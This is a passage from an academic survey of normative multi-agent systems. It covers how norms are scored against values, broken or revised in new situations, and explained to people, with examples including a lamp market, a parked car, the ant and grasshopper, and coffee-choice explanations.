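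The new approach also makes it easier to add a norm. With the rules, the designer can give the new norm a higher priority and let it override the old ones where they conflict, whereas the genetic algorithm has to run its whole search again.

### How much each norm contributes

An alignment score belongs to the whole norm system, so it doesn't show which norms are doing the work. To find out, Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the four norms one at a time, in each of the 24 possible orders, and noting how much the score changes when a particular norm arrives. The Shapley value of that norm is its average contribution:

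> φᵢ(v) = Σ_S [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ Algn(S ∪ {i}, v) − Algn(S, v) ]

Here N is the full norm system and i is the norm in question. S runs over every set of norms that excludes i, and |S| is the number of norms in it. The factorials count how often S is the set already in place when i is added.

Since the society needs some rule for each part of the tax system, removing a norm means replacing its numbers with a neutral baseline. Montes and Sierra choose a baseline with no taxes, detection or fines, and an equal share of the empty fund for each group, so everyone's wealth stays the same.

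| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Combined aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The numbers in each column should add up to the improvement over the baseline. For equality, they add up to 0.61, the difference between 0.95 and the baseline score of 0.34.

Paying the tax money back in nearly equal amounts is much more likely to produce most of the equality than collecting it is. The tax rates in the equality system are fairly similar for all groups, and a tax at the same rate for everyone leaves relative inequality unchanged, as the one-third tax did in the prisoner's dilemma. The table seems to show instead that collecting taxes creates equality and that redistribution hardly matters. Montes and Sierra read it this way, and suggest that wealth becomes more equal as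 soon as the authority has collected the tax.

Redistribution has a Shapley value of only 0.03 because of the baseline used. When the program "removes" the redistribution norm but keeps the taxes, every group still receives an equal share of the fund, so the value measures only the benefit of using slightly unequal shares instead of equal ones. Redistribution would probably have a much higher value if the baseline assumed that the authority kept the money. Shapley values can help a designer understand a norm system, but they depend on what is assumed to happen without each norm.

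A value of zero can also be misleading, because the norm may still have an effect. The collection norm has a value of 0.00 for the combined aim, which Montes and Sierra find surprising. This would mean the norm has no effect if adding a norm never lowered the score, but they found that condition holds only for the equality system. For the combined aim, collecting taxes may help alongside some norms and do harm alongside others, with the effects cancelling out on average.

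### When one norm system serves several values

Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under a norm system if the system scores at least d on every value in the set, so the highest possible d is the system's lowest score. Equality and fairness are compatible only to degree −0.28 under the norms found for equality, and to degree 0.60 under those found for fairness. A search for norms that maximise the lower of the two scores reached 0.74.

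Schwartz describes some values as generally compatible and others as generally in conflict. Here the same two values conflict under one norm system and are fairly compatible under another. So an apparent conflict between values may be a problem with the norms, and changing the norms may do more good than ranking the values. When a designer is free to look for better norms, this helps with the worry that conflicts between norms just reappear as conflicts between values. It does not help an agent that must act under the norms already in force.

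The degree of compatibility assumes that a score of 0.74 for equality is as good as 0.74 for fairness. The equality score corresponds to a Gini index of 0.13, and the fairness score means that 87 per cent of evaders are in the poorest group. The simulation doesn't show that these outcomes are equally good. Their scores match only because Montes and Sierra put both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. If they had scaled fairness differently, the search would have found a different compromise.

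The norms chosen for equality have a fairness score of −0.28, which is still poor but better than the −0.59 obtained with no norms at all. The score improves because the proportion of evaders who start in the poorest group rises from about a fifth to 36 per cent. These norms would therefore be aligned with fairness under the original definition of alignment, which averages changes, but they are misaligned under the revised one, which scores the final state. A designer needs to know which definition a reported score uses.

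### Measurement and justification

Montes treats alignment with values as the justification for introducing a norm, and holds that a norm can be moral only through its effects. Sierra and colleagues likewise assume that an action's outcomes determine its worth. If this assumption is right, the formula captures the value, and the model predicts behaviour well, then a high score is a good reason to adopt a norm. The reason is not conclusive, because another norm might serve the value better or do less damage to other values.

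Many people reject the assumption that only outcomes matter. Suppose a norm required the tax authority to seize everything owned by ten named agents, without checking whether they had paid. If the ten happened to be the evaders, the fairness score would be 1, the highest possible. Someone who thinks punishment requires evidence would reject this norm whatever its score.

A defender of the method could reply that the state should record who was punished and on what evidence. The definitions allow this, since a state can contain any information about the society. The formula could then subtract something for each punishment without evidence. But the simulation can't determine how much to subtract. Whoever writes the formula has to decide how serious it is to punish people without evidence, and would need to defend that decision by some other argument.

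Montes and Sierra contrast their approach with that of Serramia and colleagues, which they call implicitly "deontological", meaning that it judges norms by something other than their consequences. The contrast is less clear than the label suggests, since whoever supplies the promotion scores that Serramia and colleagues use may well have estimated them from consequences. A simulation is better mainly because other people can check how it calculated a number and rerun it with different assumptions.

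That makes alignment scores especially useful for testing justifications people have already given. Suppose the operator of the lamp market defends the three-day shipping deadline by saying that it makes deliveries more reliable, but in a realistic simulation just as many lamps arrive on time without it. This defence then fails even for someone who thinks things other than outcomes also matter, because it relied on a claim about outcomes.

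## Breaking and changing norms in new situations

A norm that scores well in a simulation can still fail in a situation that the simulation left out. In the lamp market, for example, the shipping norm still gives a seller three days to send a lamp whose wiring may cause a fire. There are three ways to respond:

- The seller can break the norm once. It keeps the lamp, refunds the buyer and forfeits 10 euros, and the norm stays as it was.
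- The operator can add an exception, so that sellers who report a dangerous fault may hold an item back without penalty.
- The operator can replace the norm, for instance with one that counts the three days from a safety check instead of from payment.

The seller can break the norm without asking anyone, but it has to decide within three days. Only someone with authority over the rules can add an exception to the norm or replace it. These changes affect every seller, and they can usually wait.

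People often disagree about whether an act breaches a norm. Ceci and Bianculli, in *Beyond the Digital Judge*, point out that if the principles behind a law create an exception, then in legal theory someone who acts under it has not broken the law. Their example, based on real events, is a doctor who helped patients to die in a country where this was a crime unless the sole purpose was to reduce pain. The defence argued that the doctor aimed to end suffering and that death was only a consequence. Juries acquitted him several times, then convicted him after he gave the injection himself and publicly admitted it. An agent may not find out until long after it acts whether it broke a norm or used an exception.

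### Passing a parked car

*Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) gives an everyday example of breaking a norm. Drivers in Britain must keep left, which serves both safety and progress (keeping traffic moving). A driver finds a parked car blocking the left lane while another car approaches in the right lane. Both moving cars can still stop safely.

Each of the two drivers can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 combinations. Bench-Capon and Modgil judge each combination by the drivers' progress and safety and by the safety of pedestrians, who are at risk whenever either car mounts the pavement.

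| Blocked driver | Oncoming driver | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows | Anything | Blocked driver hits the parked car and loses progress and safety |
| Stops | Anything | Blocked driver loses progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows | Head-on collision, so both lose progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Stops | Oncoming driver loses progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | Oncoming driver loses progress and safety |
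| Mounts the pavement | Anything | Pedestrians may be hurt |

The blocked driver can obey the rule by continuing, slowing or stopping, but each of these demotes at least one value that the rule is meant to promote. Changing lane breaks the rule, and its result depends on what the oncoming driver does. A driver who ranks safety above progress should stop, and Bench-Capon and Modgil think most people would. But someone who cares enough about progress to risk a collision might change lane and hope the other driver stops.

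If no car is approaching, the blocked driver should break the rule by changing lane. This is as safe as stopping and allows more progress. It is also safer than mounting the pavement, where there might be a pedestrian, however unlikely. The driver can therefore use values to decide both whether to break the rule and how, without ranking progress against safety, because no other option is better on either value.

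A ranking of values matters only when another car is approaching, and even then it is a crude guide, because the labels show whether a value is promoted or demoted but not how likely this is. A driver who put safety first and counted every risk as a demotion could never pass a parked car with traffic in sight, even half a kilometre away. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that the driver could argue about what the other driver will do, or calculate expected values. If getting past now gains 1 point and a head-on collision loses 100,000, changing lane is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below about 1 in 100,000. This is a sensible way to decide, but it requires knowing how much more one outcome matters than another, which a value ordering doesn't specify.

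Hoping that the other driver will stop is also risky because that driver may be relying on the rule. Bench-Capon and Modgil acknowledge that a driver who follows this plan assumes the oncoming driver is less reckless. But the oncoming driver may assume that the blocked driver will stay in lane, and so may not slow down. Either assumption might be reasonable alone, but together they cause a crash. If both cars run the same program, neither has reason to think the other is more cautious. Keeping left is useful largely because drivers can expect it of each other. The labels omit this benefit, since a breach that causes no collision is labelled perfectly safe.

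British drivers don't have to work this out for themselves, because the Highway Code lists passing parked vehicles as an exception to keeping left and tells drivers to give way to oncoming traffic first. This does not undermine Bench-Capon and Modgil's example, since they deliberately treat any departure from the main rule as a violation, even if the law makes an exception for it. The exception gives much the same result as their reasoning about values, and also lets the oncoming driver know what to expect.

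### The ant and grasshopper society

To illustrate lasting changes in norms, Bench-Capon and Modgil expand the fable of the ant and the grasshopper into a small society. Each summer, every agent chooses whether to work or play. Those who work produce surplus food, which they can either give to a hungry agent who played or keep for a feast in winter.

Playing is pleasant but risks an agent's life, because a player survives only if someone else has worked and is willing to share. Working is unpleasant but makes a feast possible. An agent that ranks life above pleasure will work, and this ranking justifies a norm against play. But if workers always shared, playing would be safe and agents would be tempted to break that norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore add a norm against giving food, relying on the simulations mentioned earlier, in which norms collapsed without punishment.

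The norm against giving food is harder to justify. If the ant refuses, it gains a feast and the grasshopper dies, which looks selfish. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore bring in justice, which supports punishing idleness. An agent that ranks justice above the grasshopper's life can accept the norm.

A society with these two norms can continue indefinitely, but it is a grim one. The displeasure of working cancels out the pleasure of feasting, nobody has any choice about how to live, and the only pleasures are basic ones. Adding other values justifies different norms:

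| Value added | Norms it can justify |
|---|---|
| Mercy | A worker must meet an agent's first request for food, but may not give to it again. |
| Culture | Everyone must either work or do something, such as singing, that others will pay for. |
| Honesty | Everyone must honour agreements, which makes it possible to lend money or take turns working. |

A designer who adds a value to a program may have to rebuild part of the program's model of the world, because new values often require new facts. The norm based on mercy requires a record of who has asked before, and the one based on culture requires a distinction between singing that people will pay for and idleness.

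The richer society's norms still don't settle some cases well. Suppose the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper in food for singing all summer, but the harvest fails and there is only enough for one of them. Bench-Capon and Modgil rank honesty just below life, because agents usually have some other value that gives them a reason to break an agreement. On that ranking, the ant may keep the food. But they also consider ranking honesty above an agent's own life, since agents can avoid making promises that might kill them. They quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need may lawfully take someone else's property, and note that this would equally justify the grasshopper stealing from the ant.

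This society is an illustration, not a test of whether values justify norms. Its designers chose the states, values and rankings, and could add a value whenever a norm lacked support. Bench-Capon says in *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms* that he introduced justice because the ant's refusal otherwise seemed selfish.

This freedom also means the method can support norms that many people would reject. In one version, some agents are strong enough to demand food from the others. If everyone ranks culture above bodily pleasure, it seems good for the strong to pursue the arts while the weak grow their food. A value of deference then gives the weak a reason to "know their place". Bench-Capon and Modgil use this to explain how a feudal society might keep going, but they don't recommend it. Nothing in the model would answer a serf who doubted that deference was a value at all. The example shows how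 norms can depend on values, facts and the distribution of power, but it can't show which values should be in the model.

### Deriving norms from values and context

A program can also work out norms directly from values, and recalculate them when the situation changes. *What should I do?* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2018) proposes this for software that supports people in daily life. In one example, John has back problems and uses an app that helps him live more healthily. The app encourages him not to carry an umbrella, and one day he gets caught in the rain and catches a cold.

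In their method, each action has a number for each value, which is positive if the action promotes the value and negative if it demotes it. A context factor, such as rain, changes that number. The score of an action is the total:

> score(a, C) = Σᵥ [ n(a, v) + Σ_f m(f, a, v) ]

- a is the action, and C is the set of context factors present.
- n(a, v) is the usual effect of the action on value v.
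- m(f, a, v) is the change that factor f makes to that effect, and the inner sum covers every factor in C.

An action is obligatory if its score is positive, permitted if it is zero, and forbidden if it is negative. Taking an umbrella normally scores −1 for health, so John should leave it at home. Rain adds 3, which raises the score to 2, so he should take it. The norm for rainy days overrides the general one because it is more specific.

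Tielman and colleagues also derive norms for taking sunglasses on a drive from the values of safety and punctuality. The numbers below are chosen to reproduce those norms.

| Context | Punctuality | Safety | Score | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 | 0 | May take sunglasses |
| Bright sun | −1 | 4 | 3 | Must take them |
| Running late | −3 | 1 | −2 | Must not take them |
| Bright sun and running late | −3 | 4 | 1 | Must take them |

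The program starts with no context factors, then checks them one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. It adds a norm only if the norm would change what the user does. It needs the last norm in the table because the norms for bright sun and running late conflict when both apply.

As printed in 2018, the formula adds a context number once for every value that the action affects, which would count bright sun twice here. *Deriving Norms from Actions, Values, and Context* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2019) describes the sum in words and counts the context number once. It also covers choices between alternatives. For example, if route A to the doctor normally scores 2 for safety but loses 5 late at night, its late-night score is −3. The program makes the highest-scoring route obligatory and forbids the others. If several routes tie for the highest score, it permits those.

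The main advantage is that the designer doesn't have to write a norm for every combination of circumstances. Ten context factors can combine in 1,024 ways, but the designer needs only ten adjustments for each effect of an action on a value. If the user's circumstances change, the program can update the adjustments and derive the norms again.

However, the method can handle only new combinations of familiar factors. If nobody has included icy pavements in the program, ice has no effect on its advice. The method also assumes that context factors act independently, which Tielman and colleagues acknowledge is a substantial assumption. Rain is a good reason to take an umbrella, and a light wind may hardly matter, but an umbrella can be useless in heavy rain and a gale. Adding separate adjustments for rain and wind won't capture this.

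The rule for turning scores into norms is also too strict. An action is permitted without being obligatory only if its score is exactly zero, so even the smallest benefit creates an obligation. Tielman and colleagues recognise that some of their norms seem stronger than others and suggest ranking norms by how much they affect values. They do not rank the values themselves, though weights could be added to the sum.

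They describe the results as closer to personal preferences than to the social norms that usually govern agent societies. Frequent revision is therefore fairly harmless, since nobody else's plans depend on John's umbrella. Buyers in the lamp market do plan around the shipping deadline, and they could hardly rely on one that changed with each seller's circumstances.

### Adjusting norms without moral values

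Programs can revise social norms in a running system without using moral values. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) simulates cars on a circular road with two lanes. The city council wants short trips and few cars at a standstill. It sets a speed limit with a fine, and a program adjusts the fine.

Cautious drivers prefer to go slowly. Three types of fast driver, BraveRich, BraveMiddleClass and BravePoor, break the speed limit if the fine is no more than they are willing to pay, which is 2, 1 and 0 respectively. A fine of 1 therefore deters only BravePoor drivers, a fine of 2 also deters BraveMiddleClass drivers, and a fine of 3 deters all three types.

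The program monitors how often drivers break the limit and how often the council's objectives are met. It keeps separate figures for four contexts, which combine light or heavy traffic with a clear or obstructed road. It stores them in a Bayesian network, a model that links events by their conditional probabilities. If O means that both objectives are met, then:

> P(O) = P(O | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(O | violated) × P(violated)

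If this probability falls short of the council's target, the program changes the fine using one of two strategies. With synergy, it checks whether the objectives are more likely to be met when drivers obey or when they don't, then tries the nearest fine that should move behaviour in the right direction. With sensitivity, it also estimates how much the violation rate has to change and picks a fine to match.

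Four possible fines in four contexts give 256 combinations. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested six scenarios, combining two speed limits with three mixtures of drivers. On average, the sensitivity method reached the target after about 5 steps and the synergy method after about 15. Three search methods that ignored what the program had learned took averages of 31, 36 and 209 steps. The simulation is simple, with one norm and only four fines, so it mainly shows that the learned information speeds up the search. A later paper, *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022), also uses data to revise norms that apply only under certain conditions.

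In one of the 2019 results, from the scenario with the lower speed limit and mostly cautious drivers, the target could be met only if some drivers broke the limit. When traffic was light and there was an obstacle, the best violation rate was between 9 and 17 per cent. Each type of fast driver made up about 8 per cent of the population, so a fine of 2 or 3 would have deterred too many of them. A fine of 1 fits because it allows up to 17 per cent of drivers to speed, but it makes the poor fast drivers obey while the richer ones pay to break the limit. The council's objectives don't cover this unequal effect, so the result still qualifies as a success in the program.

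A council that cares about equality might object and add an objective, such as making fines deter rich and poor drivers equally. Once the council can measure this, the program can pursue it like any other objective, whether or not anyone calls it a moral value. People use values earlier, when they decide which objectives to set, notice what they have left out, or must trade one objective off against another.

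Values can also guide an agent that has no data. The program needs to observe many cars and may have to try several fines, whereas the seller with the dangerous lamp has to decide correctly the first time. But the program measures what happens under each fine, while the examples of the parked car and the ant rely on assumed effects. If a council raised a fine because it believed this would improve traffic, monitoring could show that the higher fine had made traffic worse.

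### Does a norm keep its authority if agents can reopen it?

A serious objection to all these methods is that if agents are allowed to reconsider a norm whenever their values favour breaking it, the norm may lose all authority, and other agents can't predict what those agents will do.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of the kind of authority at stake. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he distinguished ordinary reasons, which people weigh against one another, from exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, an officer orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van, and a friend gives the soldier good arguments against it. The soldier thinks the friend may be right, but replies that this is not for him to decide. He treats the order as replacing his own judgement rather than as one more reason to weigh.

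The shipping norm needs some of this authority to be useful. Suppose each seller weighs the buyer's interest in prompt delivery against its own storage costs, other orders and chances of a better price. The buyer then learns very little from a deadline, because the lamp will arrive on time only if that seller thinks it should.

Ceci and Bianculli show how easily such weighing can favour a breach. If the fine for riding a bus without a ticket is 10 euros and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, breaking the rule saves money on average whenever a ticket costs more than 1 euro. They also describe a cryptocurrency firm that knowingly handled payments for sanctioned groups, including hackers, until the authorities fined it. A program that ranked profit first might do the same. Even a program with better values may too readily justify breaches that suit its owner. If thousands of agents run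 the same program, they may all make the same mistake at once.

Bench-Capon and Modgil explain their position using the work of the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who rejects two extremes. One is feeling sure what to do as soon as you know a situation's most general features, and the other is refusing to decide even a familiar case without examining every detail. Hare thinks wiser people think hard about the important cases and then "crystallize" the answer into a principle they can reuse with less thought. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he called the use of such principles intuitive thinking and the careful thought behind them critical thinking. People need the intuitive level because they often lack time and information, and because they are tempted to make exceptions in their own favour.

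On this view, an agent normally follows the norm and thinks about values only in unusual cases. Ceci and Bianculli add that a system that can't understand why people break norms will treat every breach alike. It could not distinguish the doctor who wanted to relieve suffering from the firm that wanted the fees.

But Hare's reply works only if the agent can recognise an unusual case without doing all the critical thinking first. If it has to compare every value each time to decide whether to reconsider the norm, the norm saves no effort and makes its behaviour no more predictable. Fast computation doesn't solve this, because a program can calculate quickly and still have poor information, or an owner who profits from its mistakes.

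Raz's later book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) suggests a better test by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even if only slightly. A total that is off by thousands may look plausible until someone adds up the numbers again. Similarly, an agent could override a norm when a quick check shows a clear failure, but not when it would have to weigh everything again to discover that the norm was slightly mistaken. Sending a customer a lamp that may start a fire is a clear failure, while a small loss of efficiency from the three-day limit is not.

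Raz also accepted that exclusionary reasons usually exclude only some considerations. A soldier who won't question an order to take a van may still refuse to commit an atrocity. The operator could likewise declare that the shipping norm excludes storage costs and better offers but not danger to the buyer. This would keep deliveries predictable while allowing sellers to hold back dangerous lamps. The trading program can apply such a limit to an unfamiliar hazard only if it recognises that the hazard threatens safety, so it needs some grasp of safety as a value, though not a full value ordering.

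The objection is strongest where others rely on the norm, or where the agent or its owner would gain from breaking it. Shipping deadlines and agreements to pay usually meet both conditions, and so does keeping left when another car is approaching. Hare's approach works better where following the norm would clearly defeat its purpose and breaking it would not upset anyone's plans, as on the empty road. It also works for the dangerous lamp, because the buyer, though relying on the deadline, would surely prefer a refund to a lamp that could start a fire.

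Agents can further protect a norm's authority by openly reporting their breaches. A seller that holds back a dangerous lamp could report what it did and accept the penalty until the operator reviews the case. The operator would learn about a gap in the norm, and sellers would find it harder to disguise selfish breaches as moral ones. The doctor in Ceci and Bianculli's example did something similar when he confessed, hoping a court would declare such acts lawful.

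If the same kind of breach keeps turning out to be right, the operator should write an exception, as Bench-Capon and Modgil recommend. The exception gives Hare's crystallised principle a public form. The agents themselves can take part if the system gives them a procedure. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes one in which agents propose, decide on and enact rule changes while the system is running. The system evaluates proposals partly by their effect on overall utility, but a similar procedure could use values instead. Until a change takes effect, every agent still knows which rules are in force.

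### Testing whether reasons help

None of these examples tests the claim that agents do better if they know the reasons behind their norms. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue from cases they constructed, Tielman and colleagues present a method without trying it on users, and Dell'Anna and colleagues compare ways of adjusting fines.

Language models make the claim easier to test, because they can receive both rules and reasons in ordinary language. A fair experiment would give two groups of agents the same model, rules and tasks, but tell only one group what each rule is for. The other group should receive unrelated text of similar length, in case longer instructions affect behaviour by themselves. It would also help to invent rules whose purposes are hard to guess. Otherwise, the model's training data may already contain the reasons, and both groups would in effect have them.

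The tasks should include some in which obeying a rule defeats its purpose and others in which breaking it would benefit only the agent. Counting only justified breaches would be misleading, since an agent that broke every rule would get a perfect score. If reasons led to more justified breaches without more selfish ones, that would be good evidence for giving agents values as well as norms. If both kinds increased, that would support the worry that agents who know what a norm is for will find too many excuses to break it.

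## Explaining norms to people

People who deal with an agent society may also want reasons. They can ask why a norm exists, why an agent obeyed it, or why an agent broke it. Suppose a hotel manager buys two lamps of the same model from one seller in the lamp market. The first arrives on time. The seller then discovers that the wiring may cause a fire, so it keeps the second lamp and refunds the price.

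| The manager's question | Answer that cites only the rule | Answer that cites values |
|---|---|---|
| Why is there a three-day limit? | The market's rules set one. | Buyers need reliable deliveries, and most sellers can ship within three days. |
| Why did the seller ship the first lamp on time? | The rule required it. | The hotel was relying on the date, and the seller knew of nothing more important. |
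| Why did the seller keep the second lamp? | It missed the deadline, so it gave a refund and forfeited 10 euros. | The wiring may cause a fire, and the seller's program ranks safety above prompt delivery. |

The answers in the middle column are all accurate, but the last one would be the same if the seller had kept the lamp because somebody offered more for it. The manager can't tell from that answer whether to use this seller again, and she doesn't learn that she should unplug the first lamp. The answer in the right-hand column helps her with both.

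Much of that help comes from the fact about the wiring, since few people who hear of a fire risk need to be reminded that safety matters. Mentioning the value is more useful when the facts leave several reasonable options. If the fault only made the lamp flicker, some sellers would ship it and others wouldn't, so the manager would need to know what this seller values most.

In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) defines value-aware AI as AI that identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and uses it to explain its own behaviour and that of others. Osman describes ongoing work on understanding value systems and abiding by them, but judges that research on value-based explanation "remains underdeveloped". The best-developed method explains agents' actions and would need to be adapted to explain norms.

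### From an action back to a value

In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues argued that an agent should be able to explain a decision by the moral values involved, and described agents that use values to choose between plans. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues developed this into a method for generating explanations. They follow the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain what they do by their desires, their beliefs and what he calls valuings, which express a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome.

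In their example, Jo is visiting a university and wants coffee, and cares most about its quality. The kitchen has bad free coffee for anyone with a staff card. Ann has a machine in her office that makes good free coffee, but Jo can use it only when Ann is in. A shop sells very good coffee at a high price. The program stores these options in a goal tree, with the goal at the top, the ways of achieving it as branches and single actions at the tips. Each branch lists a condition for using it and the coffee's quality, price and distance.

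To explain why Jo went to the shop, the program works back through the tree:

1. It finds each choice that led to the action.
2. For each choice, it lists the condition that made the chosen option possible and any conditions that ruled out other options.
3. It compares the chosen option with those that were still available, and reports that Jo preferred it.
4. It adds the goal that the action served, any later step it prepared for, and anything Jo had already tried without success.
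5. It puts the result into English, naming the quality, cost or distance that made the difference.

If Ann was out, the explanation is that Jo had money, Ann was not in her office, and the shop's coffee is better than the kitchen's.

The market's operator could explain a norm similarly if it kept a record of the candidate norms, the values each one promotes and the ranking it used. Suppose it considered shipping limits of one, three and ten days and chose three. It could truthfully tell a buyer who wants a shorter limit that one day would have shut out small sellers, and tell a seller who wants a longer limit that ten days would have made deliveries less predictable.

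### Choosing what to say

A complete explanation quickly becomes too long to be useful. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shortens it by asking which alternative the person has in mind. Suppose Jo has a staff card, fetches it and makes coffee in the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including Ann's absence and Jo's preference for the kitchen over the shop. If the person asks why Jo didn't borrow a colleague's card, the answer needs only two parts, that Jo had a card and that Jo preferred using it to borrowing one.

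In a test on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, the typical length of these contrastive answers stayed about the same once the full explanation had more than ten parts. But the method can leave out what the listener wanted to know if the program picks the wrong alternative for comparison. In one scenario, a robot turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake and didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. People preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests this was because they had never expected the robot to toss the pancake.

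### What people preferred

Winikoff and colleagues tested their explanations on 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They divided participants into three groups, told each group about a different choice of coffee, and asked everyone to rank five explanations. For the coffee in Ann's office, these were:

- a valuing and a belief: "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money"
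- the same valuing alone
- a concrete comparison: the coffee is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's
- beliefs alone: Jo has no money and Ann was in her room
- a goal and a belief: Jo wanted coffee and Ann was in her room

Participants preferred the first and third explanations to the others. They liked the bare claim about the best coffee least, except in the group where Jo went to the shop. So mentioning something the agent values isn't enough. Similarly, "We did it for safety" would probably be a poor explanation of a norm, because it doesn't say what the norm is safer than.

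Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, report a second survey, about a phone assistant called SAM that buys its owner a bus ticket without asking, although the owner usually walks or cycles home. Participants, many of them recruited through universities, again ranked five explanations. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. Mentioning that one step was needed for another, such as buying a ticket in order to catch the bus, cut the odds by 69 per cent. However, only the longest explanation mentioned this, so people may have disliked its length instead.

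Valuings had a very large effect, but the scenario partly explains it. The beliefs that no bicycle was available and that the owner had money for the bus rule out cycling and make the bus possible, but they don't explain why SAM didn't let its owner walk. Only the valuing explained that, because it included the reason that the bus was quicker and SAM believed speed mattered most to its owner. People may simply have preferred explanations that answered the question. This is still a good reason to include valuings whenever an agent had more than one option.

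Neither survey involved a norm, and the values were good coffee, low cost and a quick trip home. The results support explaining a choice by what the agent preferred, but they don't show that people want to hear about equality or safety when they ask about a rule.

### Simulated agents that give reasons

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) studies norms in a simulation with no human participants. During a pandemic, 200 agents meet at homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital. Half the agents value only health and half value only freedom, which here means following their own preferences. An agent decides whether to wear a mask and gives the agent it meets a reason, called a rationale. The listener adds any new information to its beliefs, works out what it would do in the speaker's place, and accepts the rationale if that matches what the speaker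 did.

Tzeng and colleagues compare three societies. In Share-All, agents disclose everything they know about their situation. In Share-Rules, they disclose the rules behind their decision, such as "if there is no risk and I am with a colleague, no mask". In Exanna, named after the researchers' framework, they disclose their rules but remove private details unrelated to either agent's values. The table shows averages over ten runs of 30,000 steps.

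| Measure | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of rationales accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Social experience: payoff from the agent's own action and others' reactions (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Proportion of private information withheld | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Departure from the agent's own goal (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

They measure effect size with Glass's Δ, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the comparison society. By convention, 0.8 or more is large. For social experience, Exanna's advantage is 1.80 over Share-All and 3.11 over Share-Rules. The paper gives the same two figures for accepted rationales, which is probably a mistake, since the rounded averages suggest values nearer 1 and 2. For departure from goals, the effect is 1.59 against Share-All, which was not statistically significant, and 2.89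 against Share-Rules. The effect on privacy is infinite in one comparison and almost 12,000 in the other, but only because agents in the other two societies disclosed practically everything in every run.

These effect sizes are large mainly because repeated runs of the same society gave very similar results. The proportion of rationales that listeners accepted rose by only two percentage points, and they still rejected four in ten. In a further experiment, each agent cared about both values but weighted one at 0.7 and the other at 0.3. Acceptance was then 63 per cent in Exanna and 61 and 60 per cent in the other societies.

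Agents in all three societies gave reasons and used values to decide what to do, so the experiment tests only whether values are a good guide to which details to leave out of an explanation. Some of the improvement may also have come from changes in behaviour rather than better explanations. For example, an agent might put on a mask after others reject its excuse for not wearing one. Exanna's agents got more negative reactions at first, then learned to give up their own goals more often. Agents who valued freedom got slightly less from their own choices (0.94, down from 0.96) but received better reactions.

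Simulated listeners believe every fact in a rationale, and the speaker already knows what they value. A real colleague might doubt that the office is safe, suspect an excuse, or resent finding out later that the speaker left something out.

### Is the explanation true to the decision?

When an agent explains a decision by a value, that value may not have produced the decision, as an example from Tzeng and colleagues shows. Bella goes without a mask at the office because masks give her eczema and the office is safe. Since she and her colleague Alice both care about health, Bella mentions only that the office is safe. This is true, but if she would have worn a mask there had it not given her eczema, then the eczema was the deciding reason. Bella is entitled to keep her skin condition private, but Alice would be wrong to conclude that Bella thinks nobody needs a mask in a safe office.

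A designer can check whether the reason an agent gave actually led to its decision by changing that reason, running the program again and seeing whether the decision changes. Some of Exanna's rationales would fail this test. While learning, its agents sometimes pick an action at random and, as the algorithm is written, then build a rationale from whichever of their rules favour that action. The rationale might justify the action, but it isn't why the agent chose it.

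The goal-tree method should do better because it takes its explanations from the choices the agent actually made, but it can still mislead by leaving things out. In one example from Winikoff and colleagues, Jo starts near the shop and considers quality and price equally important. The program explains that the shop was better on quality and distance, without mentioning that its coffee was the most expensive.

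For agents not built with goal trees, Winikoff suggests modelling their observed behaviour and attributing beliefs and intentions to them. The resulting explanation is an outsider's hypothesis and could be wrong even if it fits everything the agent has done so far. *AgentSpeaX* (2026) raises a related concern about two earlier methods based on dialogue and argument, which generate explanations with separate mechanisms instead of directly from the running agent.

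The 2018 method for selecting norms breaks some ties with random numbers, so the true explanation for why it chose one rule over another is sometimes chance. Similarly, if a rule began as a habit, the operator should not claim that the market adopted it for safety, even if safety is now a good reason to keep it.

### Does understanding a norm lead people to accept it?

A seller can understand that the three-day limit exists to make deliveries reliable and still reject it. She may think low prices matter more. She may agree about reliability but believe the limit makes sellers pack in a hurry and break more lamps. Or she may accept that the limit works but object that it is hardest on sellers without their own couriers. Explaining the norm's purpose could make her more opposed to it, because she would then know exactly what she disagrees with.

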